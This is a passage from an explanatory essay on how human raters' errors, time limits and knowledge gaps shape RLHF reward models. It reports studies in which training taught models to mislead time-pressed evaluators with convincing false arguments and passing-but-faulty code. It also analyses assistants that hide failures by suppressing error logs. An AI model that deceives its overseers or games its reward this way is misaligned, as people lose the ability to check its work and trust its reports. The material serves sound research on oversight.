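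To study the three separately, the researchers invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts such as who governs which country. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs and then had it complete statements of fact. Because the world was fictional, the model could not have learned the answers beforehand.

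To test denoising, each expert was given a random share of the facts and independent wrong beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the statements correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%, as the first proposition predicts.

Selection does not need a low temperature. The first proposition assumes that every expert is equally likely to have written about every question, and real authors tend to write about what they know. Suppose that a lawyer and a chemist are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% on the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and chemical questions, both score 60%. If each wrote half of the texts on both subjects, a model that imitates the texts also scores 60%. But if each wrote 80% of the texts on their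 own subject, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, more than either of them. Abreu and colleagues prove the general condition for two experts a and b:

**average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0**

Here rₐ is expert a's expected reward on a question, and gₐ is the probability that expert a wrote a given text about that question. On average across questions, the better expert must also write more often.

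Selection can correct even a mistake shared among the ten specialists. If the one who knows a topic writes about it twice as often as each of the others, 34.5% of the answers are right and 32.7% are the favoured wrong one. The two are equally common when that specialist writes 1.8 times as often.

In the selection experiment, each simulated expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. The model was nearly perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about the areas they knew. The researchers tested only fairly strong tendencies to do this. Even with the weakest, an expert was five times as likely to write down a fact from an area they knew fully as one from an area they knew nothing about. The researchers also appear to have drawn each expert's false beliefs separately, so the experiment includes specialization but not the common misconceptions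 that are meant to make selection necessary.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) had described selection two years earlier and pointed out where it fails. The same process that makes a model answer questions about insects like an entomologist makes it answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. On conspiracy theories and partisan politics, the people who write most may be the least accurate, and selection then makes the model worse than the average person. Hired raters, by contrast, usually judge whatever items they are given, so a chemist may produce as many labels about law as about chemistry, and the model has little to select on.

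To test generalization, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that take two steps, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received. One expert knew who wrote the film and another knew who had won the award, but no expert knew both. None of the experts in this experiment wrote anything false. The training data included 80,000 other two-step examples in which one expert did know both facts. The model answered 34% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, such as giving the answer that most often goes with the second half of the question. Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

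These are modest scores for a model that knew nearly all of the single facts. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model should learn to combine facts once that takes less memory than storing every two-step answer. Combining seems to meet that condition here, since it requires storing 54,500 facts instead of 80,000 answers, unless the combining itself takes a lot of memory. The model still failed on most of the new questions. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it was allowed to name the screenwriter before the award. As the researchers say, that turns the task back into selection, since some expert knows the answer to each step.

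A model can outperform every expert overall without outperforming the best expert on each question. Cunningham treats the second as a stricter standard. Neither denoising nor selection can beat the best expert on each question when somebody in the pool always knows the answer. The model trained on ten specialists who guess evenly outside their fields is more accurate overall than any of them, but it only ties with the lawyer on a legal question. Zhang and colleagues likewise say they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

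### How chess differs from open questions

Chess players share some errors too. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains that Maia's prediction is the move it gives the highest probability, without calculating what follows. So where Maia predicts the blunder, a vote among players would have chosen it. The ChessFormers' ratings suggest that such positions are a minority, at least for players rated up to 1300.

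Many judgements that people supply as training data lack the conditions that helped the chess model. A weak chess player still knows the rules, is trying to win and has some idea of what a good move looks like, while a rater outside their field may have only a rule of thumb that other raters share. Chess mistakes can also scatter over the dozens of legal moves that a position often has, but when raters compare two chatbot answers, everyone who is mistaken picks the same one. Even if one rater in ten knows which answer is right, the majority will pick the wrong one if more than 56% of the others prefer it.

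Every chess game also ends with an observation, which is the result. If most weak players fall into the same trap, a model trained on their games will too, but it will then lose and get a lower rating. When most raters share a false belief about a medicine, a model trained on their judgements will repeat it every time at low temperature, and those raters will mark the answer as correct.

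## Contractors rating chatbot answers outside their field

Unlike a game of chess, a contractor's choice between two chatbot answers produces no result to check it against. Contractors also often judge answers on subjects they have never studied.

Until a rule change reported in December 2024, contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot Gemini for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, could skip prompts that were far outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a consent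 form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to "someone better".

Google replied that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. It also said that raters comment on style and format, and that the new rule would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy because raters judge only what they understand.

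Google reportedly asked for judgements from people who did not know the subject, but the case does not show that it trained Gemini on those judgements. The word "directly" leaves room for an indirect effect. If a company compares two versions of a model by their ratings and releases the higher-scoring one, the raters' shared errors influence which version people use, even if no rating enters the training data. The new rule does a company little harm if it ignores the accuracy score whenever a rater notes that they don't know the subject, but Google did not say in its statement what it does with these notes.

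### The people who do the rating

At OpenAI the link between ratings and training is clearer. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and criticise several possible replies. Their work is meant to improve the chatbot, for example by making it less sycophantic. According to one instruction guide, answers should be accurate, helpful, and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Like InstructGPT's instructions, the guide covers both matters of fact and matters of taste.

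Raters often have little time or training. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises a 2025 *Guardian* report on Google's raters, which found that people without special expertise were checking answers about astrophysics and medicine for $16 to $21 an hour. One rater felt pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google again denied that the ratings directly affect its models.

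Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union survey of 160 American data workers, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Of these workers, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a time allowance for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. The union has an interest in such findings, and the 160 workers may not be typical, but 87% is high enough that the problem is unlikely to be rare.

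Companies also pay for expertise. Mercor, which recruits contractors for OpenAI's projects, told Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that it hires them "for their expertise and judgement". But experts' knowledge is only useful on questions from their own field. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes a journalist who checked AI-generated videos for visual flaws and unsuitable content, and who felt that the job used no journalism skills.

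Some contractors let AI do the work. Two of the people Cox interviewed said that employers had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for this, and one of them had seen it happen "all the time". A third shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. The rules forbid contractors from using AI, and even those who review others' work may not use it for grammar or translation. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that this mattered much among hundreds of raters.

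A small share of careless or dishonest raters usually doesn't change which answer wins. Suppose honest raters prefer the better of two answers 70% of the time. If a tenth of all raters choose at random, the figure falls to 68%. If that tenth always picks the answer they think is worse, it falls to 66%. Copying from a chatbot is riskier, because people who ask the same chatbot will mostly get the same verdict. If 30% of raters copy and the chatbot is wrong, the better answer gets only 49% of the votes (0.7 × 70%) and loses.

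A current chatbot probably knows more chemistry than a rater who never studied it, so copying from the chatbot could well make the average report more accurate. But the remaining errors would be the chatbot's own, which human raters are supposed to catch.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model gives each answer a score, but raters usually supply only choices between answers. To connect the two, most companies use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

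**P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

Two answers with equal rewards each win half of the comparisons between them. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. These rates depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives the raters' actual choices the highest possible probability. If A won a share w of its comparisons with B, the best fit is the one where the formula's probability equals w. Solving for the rewards gives

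**r_A − r_B = ln(w/(1 − w))**

Suppose a question has a short correct answer and a long wrong one. 30% of the raters know the subject and pick the correct answer. The other 70% don't know it, and 80% of them pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The wrong answer therefore wins 70% × 80% = 56% of comparisons, and the correct one wins the other 44%. This makes the wrong answer's reward ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24 higher. If the 70% had chosen at random instead, the correct answer would have won 65% of comparisons, and its reward would have been 0.62 higher.

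Collecting more comparisons makes the wrong result more certain:

| Comparisons | 95% interval for the wrong answer's lead | Chance that the wrong answer wins most of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.15 to 0.64 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 to 0.37 | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 to 0.28 | practically 100% |

The reward model always scores the wrong answer higher, so it now does worse than a rater drawn at random, who picks the correct answer 44% of the time. In chess, taking the majority choice likewise turned a common mistake into a constant one.

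Real data sets seldom contain thousands of comparisons of the same two answers, but a reward model pools similar cases and so learns general features such as length. Suppose half of the comparisons are like the one above, and the other half put a long correct answer against a short wrong one. In the second half, the raters who know and most of those who don't favour the same answer, so the correct one wins 30% + 56% = 86% of the time, a lead of 1.82. A reward model that adds one bonus for correctness and another for length fits both results if correctness is worth 0.79 and length 1.03. It rewards correctness, but it still scores a long wrong answer higher than a short correct one, even on subjects that all the raters would have known.

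Training a chatbot for reward then favours the long wrong answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard formula for the ideal outcome of such training, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the products to add up to 1. β measures how strongly training pursues reward. If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often, after training it gives the wrong one 56% of the time when β is 1 and 92% when β is 10.

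A share of 56% can also arise when both answers are correct and slightly more raters like the longer one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces most disagreements between raters to causes such as vague tasks or differing tastes in style, which standard Bradley–Terry models do not account for. The formula produces the same lead of 0.24 whether the raters differ in taste or in knowledge.

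Raters can share an error without influencing one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing work may change what raters prefer. If bad conditions pushed most raters the same way, averaging their ratings would not remove the shift. The paper presents this effect as a hypothesis and includes a plan for testing it, but no measurements. It also notes that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less from people who compare answers.

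### Length, jargon and agreement

The 80% in the worked example is invented. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly people and reward models favour five features of chatbot answers: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote that version to have less, so that both answers in the pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority's choice. Four reward models, all trained on the same large collection of comparisons, also scored the pairs.

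People chose the padded answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Across all five features, the preference models in the study, which included chatbots acting as judges, disagreed with the human majority about 40% of the time. Lists were an exception because both people and the reward models strongly favoured them.

Most people rejected the padding, which seems to contradict the worked example. But the questions were mostly everyday ones, such as the benefits of exercise, and each participant judged at most three pairs and had to justify every choice in writing. Contractors with unfamiliar topics and tight deadlines may behave differently. The study did not vary how much the raters knew, so it can't show whether knowing less makes people prefer longer answers.

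The training data suggest how a reward model can end up with a stronger bias than people have. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. In ordinary data, an answer with more technical terms may also contain more information, so some of this preference is reasonable. But a reward model that learns a small bonus for jargon will also apply it when two answers are otherwise the same, and then the bonus decides which one scores higher.

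Evidence is mixed on whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. In the controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more agreeable answer only about half the time, while chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that even a small preference for agreement can affect a model. Light training makes the model agree with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing answers have higher rewards, on average, than correcting ones. The effect nearly vanishes if the original model is already sure of its answer whatever the user says, because it then produces almost no alternative answers for training to favour.

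*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), a small comparison of medical answers, comes closer to testing raters' knowledge. Three chatbots each answered the same 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the chatbots, with ChatGPT scoring highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three about equally well.

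However, the two groups answered different questions. Physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and harm, while laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. All three chatbots could therefore have been equally readable and still differed in accuracy. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, so a reward model trained on lay ratings of clarity would have favoured the less accurate ones. For Gemini, though, laypeople tended to place more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. With 30 answers per chatbot, neither pattern is certain.

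### Ratings that change from one day to the next

Some ratings in RLHF data are inconsistent, unlike a steady preference for length or jargon. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that the same person had given to identical or very similar material on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in one data set and 36% in the other. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings ("Hello", and an offer to help) at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the highest possible harmfulness score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and a zero to a reworded version.

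Removing the least consistent raters flipped nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts on harmfulness because those raters also tended to give lower harm ratings. The consistent raters aren't necessarily right, and part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Screening out inconsistent raters would be difficult, because age, politics, personality and similar traits hardly predicted inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. They leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

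### Letting raters skip

In the worked example, if every rater who didn't know the answer skipped the question, only correct choices would remain. The correct answer would take the lead even if only 29% of them skipped, provided the skippers were a random selection of those who didn't know. The old Gemini rule could therefore have been useful even if most unqualified raters had ignored it.

But skipping removes guesses more reliably than misconceptions, because people can skip only if they notice that they don't know, and those who trust the long answer may feel sure of themselves. If the only raters who skip are the 14% who would have picked the short answer by luck, the wrong answer's share rises from 56% to 65%.

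Skipping a task may also cost the rater money. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A rater who isn't paid to wait has a good reason to accept whatever task appears, even if it is outside their field.

Google's new rule keeps information that is lost when raters skip answers outside their field, because a person who knows no chemistry can still judge whether a chemistry answer is readable. The rule would do little harm if raters scored accuracy and style separately and the company used accuracy scores only from people who knew the subject. It does much more harm if each answer gets one overall score, because a judgement of style then counts as a judgement of the whole answer.

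### Sending questions to experts

Sending each question to people who know the field addresses the problem more directly. If raters have the same habits as before, raising the share who know the subject from 30% to 37.5% lets the correct answer win half of its comparisons. Raising it to 90% lets the correct answer win 92%. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three of their own researchers, instead of online workers, judge the pairs on vagueness because those pairs concerned research on language processing.

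Someone still has to decide who counts as an expert on what. The physicians in the medical comparison worked in fields that included radiology and anaesthetics, and each rated answers to all 30 questions. Experts can also share errors, as Goldberg's clinicians did.

A cheaper approach is to use an algorithm to find the reliable raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison has a hidden true preference, and estimates that preference together with each rater's reliability, much as Dawid and Skene did for anaesthetists. *RE-PO* (2025) lowers a rater's influence when their choices repeatedly conflict with the preferences the model is learning. In tests on real data, it assigned most raters high reliability and gave a smaller group much less influence.

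These two methods share a weakness with the agreement-based methods described earlier. If a data set contains many questions like the one in the example, both methods will treat the knowledgeable raters as unreliable.

### Adjusting the formula for what raters know

Developers can keep the same raters and change how the reward model interprets their choices. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes a Bradley–Terry model that accounts for how well a rater's choices are likely to match their true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

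One simple way to write such an adjustment uses k, the probability that a rater knows the subject, and g, the probability that a rater who doesn't know it picks the correct answer anyway:

**P(rater picks the correct answer) = k × (Bradley–Terry probability) + (1 − k) × g**

The reward model then fits the Bradley–Terry part only to the choices it attributes to knowledgeable raters. In the example, k is 30% and the correct answer wins 44% of comparisons. The result depends on what one assumes about the other 70%:

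| Assumed share of the others who pick the long wrong answer | Implied share of knowledgeable raters who pick the correct answer | Correct answer's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 60% | 53% | 0.13 |
| 70% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 80% (the true figure) | 100% | no upper limit |

If the model's builder assumes that people who don't know the answer toss a coin, the adjustment makes the mistake three and a half times as large. Coin-tossers alone would have given the correct answer 35% of the vote, so the formula attributes its low total to the people who know. REALM also uses the coin-toss assumption for questions with two options. Assuming instead that people who don't know pick the longer answer more than 59% of the time puts the correct answer ahead, so a rough estimate is enough if it reflects their preference for length.

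Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models 500 extra training pairs each for padding, jargon and vagueness, and the losing answer in each pair had more of that feature. The models' preference for padded answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure. Agreement with people's choices improved by about 15 percentage points for jargon but by less than 4 for length. To use this method, researchers must know in advance which features raters overvalue.

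The lean can also be estimated from the raters' choices if some groups of raters know more than others. Suppose a test with known answers shows that 10% of one group and 60% of another know the subject. Under the same assumptions as before, the first group chooses the correct answer in 28% of comparisons and the second in 68%. Each 10-point increase in the share of raters who know the subject raises the share of correct choices by 8 points, so a group in which everyone knew the subject would choose the correct answer 100% of the time. The builder never has to learn the answer to the question being rated, provided that the raters who don't know the subject have the same habits in both groups.

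A single group of raters provides no basis for extrapolation. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting evaluators' feedback using a model of what they believe, and analyses when the feedback would still be ambiguous.

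## Evaluators with too little time to check

A rater who knows a subject may still lack the time to check an answer about it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge answers that a model produced before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the answers were hardly more accurate, but people misjudged more of them.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

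In the first task, a fairly small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Participants saw the question, the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and most people would need more than ten minutes to read one. In the second task, another model wrote Python programs, and participants had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could run the program on their own tests.

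Both tasks have reference labels. For each passage, three to five people had decided on the right answer without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed every test the data set had for it, 34 on average.

The 35 people who judged the passages were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten who judged programs were students with experience in Python. Wen and colleagues dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round and paid more for correct verdicts, so the participants were probably more careful than a typical contractor.

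The evaluators' verdicts were used only to measure the result. Training used rewards that were easier to obtain, two for the passages and one for the programs. For the passages, the "task-specific" reward model had learned from other people's verdicts on the same kind of question and argument, and the "general" one from users' choices between chatbot answers on the public website Chatbot Arena. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so a program was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated participants in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The imitation was fairly good, correlating with people's verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

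| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Rise in approval of all answers | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, participants ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

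Lower effort by participants doesn't explain the higher error rate. They did not know which version of the model they were judging, used their full three minutes on the passages from both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds against 540). A few gullible participants don't explain it either, since the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of participants in the three cases.

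Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more coherent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The faulty programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic after training, so participants had to rely on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one case, a participant accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3%, was rejected.

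Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on the reference labels. This improved accuracy, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. On the passages, many participants now said they were unsure, because this training did not improve the models' arguments.

### The missing passages

The experiment had a flaw that the paper did not mention. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the 2026 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. The model in training received only the opening of the passage, cut to fit a limit of 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, it judged that 86–88% of the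 shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

If a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, training can raise the score only by improving the arguments. In the critics' runs, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. This required a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from using the full passages. They did not repeat the human study or retrain with the other two rewards.

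The original researchers replied that the missing information was a realistic part of the design, since people short of time can't check a long source either. They added that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. The critics object that the researchers mentioned none of this in the paper and presented their method as standard practice.

Withholding the passage from the reward model is a harsh but defensible way to imitate a rater who has three minutes. It is harder to defend withholding most of the passage from the model in training, because a company would probably not train a chatbot on questions it cannot answer. The repaired experiment gives the reward model everything it needs to check the answer, so the reward model no longer imitates a rater who is short of time. Nobody has yet run an experiment in which the model can find the answer but the rater cannot check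 it. The participants did misjudge more answers after the model was trained, but ordinary RLHF would probably raise their error rate by less.

The result for programs is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and its limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged dense programs. Still, most descriptions were complete, and accuracy barely rose.

Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other tests. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and literally true statements that give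 a false impression. The gap between how pleasing and how accurate answers are therefore doesn't depend on the missing passages, although these figures don't show how often evaluators were wrong.

### An error rate that rises during training

Raters' error rate can rise during RLHF, unlike in training on a fixed set of labels, because RLHF can make the answers that raters misjudge more common.

Suppose a chatbot can solve half of the questions it gets and can only give wrong answers to the rest. Raters approve all of its correct answers. Of its wrong answers, 90% are clumsy and 10% are polished. Raters approve 10% of the clumsy ones and 80% of the polished ones. We can use the approval rate as the reward in the previous section's formula, e^(β × reward), where a larger β means stronger pursuit of reward.

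| β | Share of wrong answers that are polished | Wrong answers that raters approve | Raters' overall error rate | Approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 10% | 17% | 8.5% | 58.5% |
| 2 | 31% | 32% | 16% | 66% |
| 5 | 79% | 65% | 33% | 83% |
| 10 | 99% | 79% | 40% | 90% |

In every row, the chatbot is right half of the time and the raters have the same habits. The raters' error rate still rises from 8.5% to 40%. Approval rises by more than 30 points, which would look like an improvement to anyone who measured only approval.

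The result doesn't depend much on the particular numbers. As β grows, approval of wrong answers rises at a rate equal to the variance in how convincing those answers are, so it stays level only if raters approve every wrong answer equally often. The calculation assumes that the chatbot has no correct answer to give. When it has one that raters prefer, the same pressure makes it more accurate, as in the repaired experiment.

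A company that tests its raters on the untrained model's answers would therefore record an error rate of 8.5%, and could misjudge their error rate on the finished model's answers by a factor of nearly five. Reliability weights like those Dawid and Skene estimated can mislead in the same way if they come from answers written before training. The company has to measure again on the new answers, using reference labels from someone who had time to check.

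Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, suggest that raters need to see the right answers to grow warier as polished wrong answers become more common. Participants discussed five reasoning questions, for up to five minutes each, with an AI assistant that argued for one of two answers. When nobody told them the right answer, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that had always been right 38% of the time. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. Raters of chatbot answers usually don't get this feedback.

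### Rewarding what the rater believes happened

When an assistant does part of its work in the background, even unlimited time doesn't let a rater see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences mathematically. Their model has these parts:

- A course of events, s, is everything that happened, step by step. Its true value to the rater is G(s).
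- The rater sees only O(s), for example a log file.
- Having seen it, the rater gives each possible course of events s′ a probability, B(s′ | O(s)).
- The rater compares two logs by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the value they expect given these beliefs.

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns the believed value of each course of events, not its true value:

**believed value of s = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)**

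The difference between believed and true value is an overestimate if it is positive and an underestimate if it is negative. Averaged over everything the assistant does,

**believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation**

Suppose training finds the behaviour with the highest believed value, and this is not the best behaviour. Its believed value is then higher than the best behaviour's, and its true value is lower. By the equation, it must also have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant looks better by causing false beliefs. They call the second *overjustification*, because the assistant gives up some true value to make a good impression. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the events fully determine what the rater sees.

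The simplest example is an assistant that installs one program and may then try to install a second that depends on it. Installing only the first is worth 1. If the second installation succeeds, the total is 11, and if it fails, the total is −4. The assistant can also hide a failure from the log by suppressing error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one lowers the total by a further r, to −5 when r = 1.

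If the log shows the first installation and nothing about the second, the assistant either stopped there or failed silently. Let h be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure. The rater then values this log at (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h. An open failure is worth −4, so suppressing errors looks better when 1 − 6h > −4, which is when h is below 5/6, or about 83%. The general threshold is 5/(5 + r).

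| | Stop after the first program | Try the second openly | Try it with errors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second installation works half of the time** | | | |
| True value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Believed value, suspicion 50% | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Believed value, suspicion 90% | −4.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| **Second installation works one time in ten** | | | |
| True value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Believed value, suspicion 50% | −2 | −2.5 | −0.7 |
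| Believed value, suspicion 90% | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

When the second installation works half of the time, the assistant should try it and leave any errors visible. A rater with 50% suspicion teaches it to hide its errors, while a rater with 90% suspicion teaches it the right behaviour. When the installation nearly always fails, the assistant should stop after the first program. But the log then looks the same as if the assistant had hidden a failure, so a suspicious rater marks it down heavily. The assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it has nothing to hide. This is called overjustification, and no level of suspicion leads to the best behaviour in this second case.

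The rater's suspicion stays fixed here while the assistant's behaviour changes. Once the assistant has learned to always try the second program with errors suppressed, a silent log always means a hidden failure, and a rater who knew this would be 100% suspicious. Lang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would value that behaviour correctly, even without seeing any logs. People who adjust as slowly as Jones and colleagues' participants did without feedback are far from that ideal.

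### Modelling the rater's beliefs

If designers knew what a rater believed had happened, they could apply the rating to those events instead of the actual ones. Lang and colleagues tried this in a simulation in which the rater's beliefs were known exactly. The method found the best behaviour in three of four cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

In the fourth case, the rater's choices did not contain enough information to determine the true values. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the choices depend only on the average value of the two outcomes. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, values of 1 and 21 fit the choices as well as the true values of 11 and 11. A system that assigned 21 to a success with errors suppressed would keep suppressing them.

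Real people don't hold probabilities over every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, the 2025 follow-up, therefore describes beliefs as a list of features, each of which the rater believes to be present to some degree:

**rating = sum over features of (believed strength × value to the rater)**

One of its examples comes from an older experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Designers who knew these raters thought they had seen a grasp could conclude that grasping the ball is valuable, and give no credit for hovering in front of it.

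For this to work, the raters' beliefs have to vary enough. Suppose a rater believes that every readable answer is correct and every unreadable one is wrong, and rates the readable ones 10 points higher. The rater may care only about correctness, only about readability, or about both, and more ratings like these won't show which. Ratings of answers that the rater believes are readable but wrong would resolve this. The paper calls a belief model *complete* if the available ratings leave no such ambiguity. This happens when the combinations of features that raters believe they have seen linearly span all the combinations that can really occur.

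Designers also need to know the rater's beliefs, and nobody has a full list of the features people use. The paper shows that an approximate model will do if it is complete and can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows. It proposes building such a model from a large pretrained AI system, hoping that weighted sums of the system's internal features can reproduce the features people use, but it does not test this in experiments. Even with a perfect model of the rater, designers would still have to find out which features an answer really has. For example, they might know that a rater liked an answer because it seemed correct without knowing whether it was.

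### Correcting the examples instead of the model

Human comparisons can also serve to repair training data. Companies usually train a chatbot first on *demonstrations*, answers that people have written for it to imitate, and only then on comparisons. A common method for the second stage is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's probability as the answer's reward:

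**implied reward = c × ln(new probability / original probability)**

Training adjusts the probabilities until these rewards fit the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant c controls how far the model can move from where it started. It corresponds to 1/β in the e^(β × reward) formula, so a small c amplifies raters' errors, as a large β does. A large c limits that damage but also prevents the model from unlearning mistakes in the demonstrations.

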